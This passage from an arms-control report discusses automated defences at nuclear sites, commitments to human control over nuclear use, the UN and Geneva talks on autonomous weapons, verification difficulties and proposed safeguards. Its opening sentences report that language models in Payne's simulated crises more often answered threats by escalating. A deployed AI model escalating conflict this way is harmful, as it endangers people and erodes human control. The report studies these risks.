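RAND's game and Lin-Greenberg's experiments used different methods, and both found that human deaths change a crisis. RAND and Payne both found that time pressure can lead to escalation, but the pressure came from fast weapons in RAND's game and from a fixed final turn in Payne's. The results on threats conflict. Explicit nuclear threats made British respondents less willing to act, but Payne's models more often responded to threats by escalating. The respondents were answering questions about a distant war, while the models were playing to win a game.

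The most informative study of autonomous defences would present a crisis in which a defence at one side's nuclear base mistakenly destroys the other side's aircraft. Researchers would randomly vary whether a person or a machine fired and whether anyone was aboard the aircraft, then record whether the other side believed the shot was an accident and whether it raised its nuclear alert.

It is hard to predict how a rival would react to a machine's mistake. The mistake may be easier to forgive, because the machine's owner can blame a fault and switch it off. It may also be more alarming, because the same software could be running at every other base and the owner may not be able to explain why the machine fired. Payne's simulated accidents are a step towards testing this, but they used language models instead of frightened people.

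The experiment would need many more players than the existing games. Suppose the other side raises its alert in 30 per cent of games when a person fired and in 50 per cent when a machine did. Researchers would need about 93 games of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. Even with only four players per game and a scripted opponent, that is more than 700 people, compared with Lin-Greenberg's 28. A survey experiment with the same story would be a cheaper start, though it would leave out the arguments between players that made his games informative.

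In March 2025 more than 100 participants from over two dozen American federal agencies took part in a tabletop exercise on drone defence, the sixth in a series, according to RAND's *Defending U.S. Military Bases Against Drones?* (2025). The series covers threats, equipment and legal powers. An exercise about a mistaken shot would need some of the same people, along with players who know how officials in Moscow or Beijing would interpret the shot. Lin-Greenberg suggests repeating his own games with players from outside the United States.

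## Which rules apply, and could anyone check them?

Nuclear-armed states have promised in several statements that a person will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Those promises don't cover the guns and jammers that guard the launchers. Rules on autonomous weapons cover such guns, but they are the same for a gun beside a missile silo as for a gun anywhere else. Hardly any of these commitments is legally binding, and a rival has almost no way to check compliance.

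### Promises about the launch decision

In 2022, France, Britain and the United States jointly promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They made the promise ahead of a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed more narrowly that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Software that warns a president of incoming missiles heavily informs that decision, so the 2022 promise arguably covers it, but the 2024 statement does not.

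The US defence act for 2025 includes a statement of policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, such as checking messages from commanders and requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's order. The statement sets no penalty. In 2023, Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House introduced a stricter bill that would have barred spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass in that Congress.

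The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command system, including any AI within it. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines to that effect and to voluntarily tell other governments how they apply them. Like other Assembly resolutions of this kind, it is not binding.

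The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, notes that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

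France, Britain and the United States voted against a resolution whose preamble takes note of their own promises. One reason is that a government that promises a human decision can still automate the sensors and communication links that feed into it. Requiring human control of the entire command system could rule out some of that automation.

In October 2026 India told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*. At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

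### Rules for autonomous weapons

The most detailed rules on autonomous weapons are internal US policy. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each shot. A weapon that selects and attacks its own targets normally needs approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

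The directive exempts some weapons from that senior review. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend crewed bases against sudden or overwhelming attack, provided they fire at objects, not people. Another covers autonomous systems that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. An autonomous gun that shot down drones over Barksdale, with an operator ready to stop it, could therefore probably skip the review. The case of a silo is less clear, because its crew sits in a bunker some kilometres away. The directive still holds exempt weapons to its testing and training standards, but it sets no extra test for weapons whose mistakes could alarm a nuclear rival.

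The United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023, and nearly 60 states had joined it by the end of 2024. It calls for them to test their systems, train people to resist automation bias and keep the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. The first version included a pledge on human control of nuclear use, but the November 2023 revision dropped it. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* notes that the Trump administration has not rescinded the declaration.

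Summits on responsible military AI have covered similar ground. The 2024 Seoul summit restored the nuclear pledge alongside general principles for military AI, and 61 states endorsed the result, though China did not. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Governments plan to meet again in Nairobi in April 2027, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

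The talks that could produce a treaty are also the slowest. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Brazil and six other countries proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

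The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considered it a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had asked for negotiations in a UN vote the month before.

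The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and restrictions on the rest. Under such a treaty, Russia could not use the Dym-2's reported automatic mode against intruders on foot, but it could probably still let a gun fire automatically at drones, within limits.

A Geneva treaty might still not cover the most dangerous moment, a crisis before fighting begins. The convention is part of humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. If an autonomous gun at a bomber base shot down a foreign aircraft during such a crisis, lawyers could dispute whether the treaty applied.

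### Where the commitments leave a gap

| Commitment | Launch decision | Warning and advice | A gun at a nuclear site | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, British and US statement, 2022 | Covered | Covered if "critical" | Not covered | None |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | None |
| US defence act for 2025 | Covered | Partly covered | Not covered | Domestic statement of policy |
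| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Covered | Covered | Not covered unless it is part of the command system | None |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | No specific rule | Not covered | Covered, often without senior review | Binds US forces |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | No specific rule | General principles | General principles | None |
| Geneva talks | Not the subject | Not the subject | Possibly covered from 2028 | Undecided |

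The fourth column is the weakest. Only the Pentagon's directive clearly covers a gun at a nuclear site, and it often exempts the gun from senior review. In 2024 the Arms Control Association complained that none of the main initiatives dealt properly with the ways autonomous weapons could lead to nuclear escalation. Diplomats have kept autonomous weapons and nuclear forces apart partly because governments that will talk about drones often refuse to discuss their nuclear forces in the same talks, and because the Geneva convention is, by its title, about conventional weapons.

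Such a gun could come under the UN resolution by accident. If its alarm automatically sent bomber crews to their aircraft, the gun would arguably be part of the nuclear command system, and the Assembly's demand for human control would apply to it. The wrongly wired alarm at Volk Field sent interceptor pilots to their aircraft in this way in 1962.

### Why some states resist binding rules

American objections are as much about the UN as about the weapons. In December 2025 the General Assembly also voted 167 to 5 for talks on military AI in general, with the United States and Russia opposed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's warning about a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The talks went ahead in Geneva in June 2026 and were the first on the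 subject under the UN, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

Russia has long held that existing humanitarian law is enough. According to América TeVé's *Naciones en la ONU sobre robots asesinos con IA acuerdan más diálogos*, campaigners blame Russia for much of the delay in Geneva and think that it, like the United States, wants to be free to develop such weapons. China has supported a ban, but only on a very narrow class of weapon. Its 2022 proposal covered lethal weapons that nobody can stop once they start, that act without any human involvement from beginning to end, that kill indiscriminately and that change their own behaviour by learning. It would not cover an autonomous gun guarding a missile silo if someone could switch the gun off.

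The resisting states have a better argument about site defences than about most autonomous weapons. Requiring a person to approve every shot would do little harm on a quiet night, but in an attack by dozens of drones it could cause a state to lose its bombers. A state that obeyed the rule would also have no way of knowing whether its rival did. But this argument doesn't count against a rule that lets machines fire at small drones and forbids them to fire at anything that might have people aboard.

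Most of these governments accept voluntary cooperation more readily than binding law. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, set up a centre on AI and security in 2026 with money from all five major nuclear powers, according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026). A proposal in September would also create an alert system for the United States and China to warn each other of dangerous AI problems.

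### What counts as human control?

Nearly every text above relies on human control, but governments may mean different things by it. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found that states broadly agree on keeping people in nuclear decisions but have not defined which actions a person must oversee. States also disagree on what a nuclear command system is. The American definition covers the infrastructure for monitoring, planning, deciding and directing forces, while the Chinese term refers mainly to software and applications.

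A president might approve a strike with two minutes left to decide, after reading a summary that software wrote from sensor data that software sorted. This would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement because a person made the decision, but the president may not have had real control over that decision. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, makes this point about leaders who depend on AI assessments to keep up. Robin Geiss, the head of UNIDIR, said in October 2026 that it was "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control".

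Site defences raise the same problem on a smaller scale. An operator may approve each target, approve a whole wave at once, or only switch the gun on at dusk. Each could count as human control, but the difference would matter a good deal to a rival. A usable rule would have to state how long the operator has for each target, what the operator can see besides the machine's assessment, and whether the gun holds fire if the operator doesn't respond. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn a broad principle into operational safeguards for launch authority.

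### Why nobody can count software

Nuclear arms control developed around objects that inspectors could count. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, during which inspectors could count the warheads on a chosen missile. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The two countries therefore lost their checks on warheads, which are fairly easy to verify, at about the time they began to need checks on software as well.

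A gun looks the same from outside whether or not it needs an operator's approval to fire. An inspector who watched an operator approve every shot in a demonstration would learn only how the gun behaved that day. The owner could change the mode with a switch an hour later, or replace the program over a cable and copy it to every other site. In principle, an inspector could take a digital fingerprint of the program, a short code that changes whenever the program does, and compare it with one taken the following year. That would show whether the program had changed but not what it does. It would also require a state to let foreign specialists handle the computers beside its missiles.

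Even a gun's owner would struggle to prove that it was safe. To be 95 per cent sure that it wrongly engages fewer than one in 10,000 harmless contacts, engineers would have to watch it handle about 30,000 of them without a mistake. At 30 contacts a night that would take 1,000 nights, and they would have to start again after a major software update. The nuclear command system as a whole would be even harder to prove safe. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, no current model or simulation can capture the entire system during a real crisis.

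Secrecy also makes compliance harder to check, because a state that showed a rival how its operators approve a shot, or how its command links work, would reveal what to attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that countries may have no way to verify that humans control each other's nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes that military officials report regularly on their use of AI tools in nuclear operations and that independent auditors check their practice. Audits by a state's own citizens are plausible, but it is much harder to imagine Russia or China admitting foreign auditors, or the United States doing so first.

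### An incidents agreement for machines

Rules about behaviour avoid some of these difficulties, since the other side can see whether a vessel keeps its distance without reading its code. The usual model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies reached in 1972 after years of harassing each other. In May 1967 an American destroyer had collided with Soviet warships on two successive days, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The agreement requires ships to stay clear of each other and to signal before certain manoeuvres, bans simulating attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side, and provides for officers to meet every year to review complaints. The negotiators considered a fixed minimum distance but left it out.

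Horowitz's proposed agreement on autonomous incidents would apply the idea to uncrewed vehicles. It could require owners to program their vehicles to signal sharp turns, keep a set distance from a rival's group, and wait before classing a manoeuvre as an attack. Such rules would have prevented the hypothetical exchange around the missile submarine, which began when a tracker turned. They would not help with guns on land, which have no rival machines near them.

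Navies that use drones to follow submarines would object, because a tracker that stays 12 kilometres away may lose its target. A government might also not want to admit that its trackers are there. China has been wary of rules for encounters with the US Navy, partly for fear that they would make American patrols near its coast look legitimate. And the 1972 agreement barely covers submerged submarines, so the hardest part of the new agreement would have no model.

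### Reviews that a state can do alone

A fail-safe review is an independent check of whether a state's nuclear and related systems are as secure as possible against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. A US review from 1990 to 1992, led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, led to stronger locks on submarine missiles. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants all nuclear-armed states to carry out new reviews that take account of AI. It argues that older reviews assumed systems behave largely as designed and engineers can test them adequately, and that both assumptions may no longer hold.

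The proposal concentrates on AI in intelligence, targeting, cyber operations and advice to leaders, but its phrase "nuclear and related systems" could easily cover site defences too, and it should. Reviewers could trace every automatic link between a base's guns, alarms and aircrews. Such a check might have found the wiring error at Volk Field before October 1962. In the earlier arithmetic for a severe crisis, four safeguards that each fail half the time let one mistaken shot in 16 lead to a rival's alert. If a review cut the failure rate of two of them to one in four, the share would fall to one in 64.

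A state can carry out this review without a rival's consent and without revealing the findings. That makes it the easiest proposal to adopt, but it also limits what the review can achieve, because a rival learns only that it took place. As Sagan would expect, the objections would come from within the state, from commands that do not want outsiders judging their work.

### Keep-out zones and separate command systems

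India and Pakistan already have a modest keep-out zone. Under a 1991 agreement, each keeps its combat aircraft at least ten kilometres from the other's airspace. A separate 1988 agreement forbids attacks on nuclear installations, mainly reactors and fuel plants, and the two governments exchange lists of them every January.

A similar zone for drones around nuclear bases would give operators time to check targets. A drone takes 12 minutes to cross ten kilometres at 50 kilometres an hour, and two minutes and 24 seconds at 250. An operator who spends ten seconds on each target could check 14 in the shorter time, if the sensors can detect drones at that distance. Operators could also more easily treat anything inside the zone as hostile.

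Such a zone suits silos and bomber bases, whose locations are already known. Around mobile launchers, it would reveal their location, which the owner most wants to hide. The zone would not bind a hobbyist, and a country at war, as Ukraine is, would have no reason to sign. The United States would probably be reluctant to give up flights near Chinese or North Korean launchers that it wants to track.

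Notification is easier to arrange. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1988 to tell each other about long-range missile launches in advance, and Russia said in 2023 that it would keep doing so even as it suspended New START. States could also announce in peacetime that aircraft near certain sites risk automatic fire during an alert. A first announcement during a crisis would be more likely to frighten a rival than to reassure it.

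Of the proposals here, separating nuclear from conventional command would do the most to keep a conventional air strike from looking like the start of a nuclear one. It would also be the slowest and most expensive, because it requires new radars, satellites and communication links. China may want the ambiguity, as Acton and colleagues noted, and the United States depends on satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. American and Chinese definitions also differ, so negotiators would first have to agree on what they were separating. Any state could adopt a smaller version by keeping the network that runs a base's guns apart from the one that alerts its nuclear forces, so that a warning has to pass through a person.

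### Limits on what a site defence may attack

States could also limit the weapons themselves. An automatic gun at a nuclear site might fire only at small, uncrewed aircraft, only over the site, and only a set number of times before it needs a person's approval to continue. Firing at anything that could be carrying people would always need approval, because Lin-Greenberg found that officers respond far more strongly to a dead crew than to a lost drone. No defence would fire back automatically at the source of an attack. The Pentagon could adopt most of these limits by tightening the exemption in its own directive, an exemption that already excludes weapons that target people.

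Military planners would object that a published limit helps an attacker. A government could publish the principle and keep the numbers secret, though that would give a rival less to rely on. Russia would have another objection, because its silo guns exist largely to stop saboteurs on foot.

A weapon's size and range are easier to verify than its software. Satellite photographs have already shown new turrets at Kozelsk, and a gun with a range of 400 metres cannot hit an airliner at cruising height or a target across a border, whatever software it runs. States that wanted a rule others could check might therefore begin by allowing only short-range weapons to fire without human approval. This rule would be hardest to apply at bomber bases, whose defenders want interceptor drones that can meet an attack several kilometres out, over countryside where light aircraft and hobbyists also fly.
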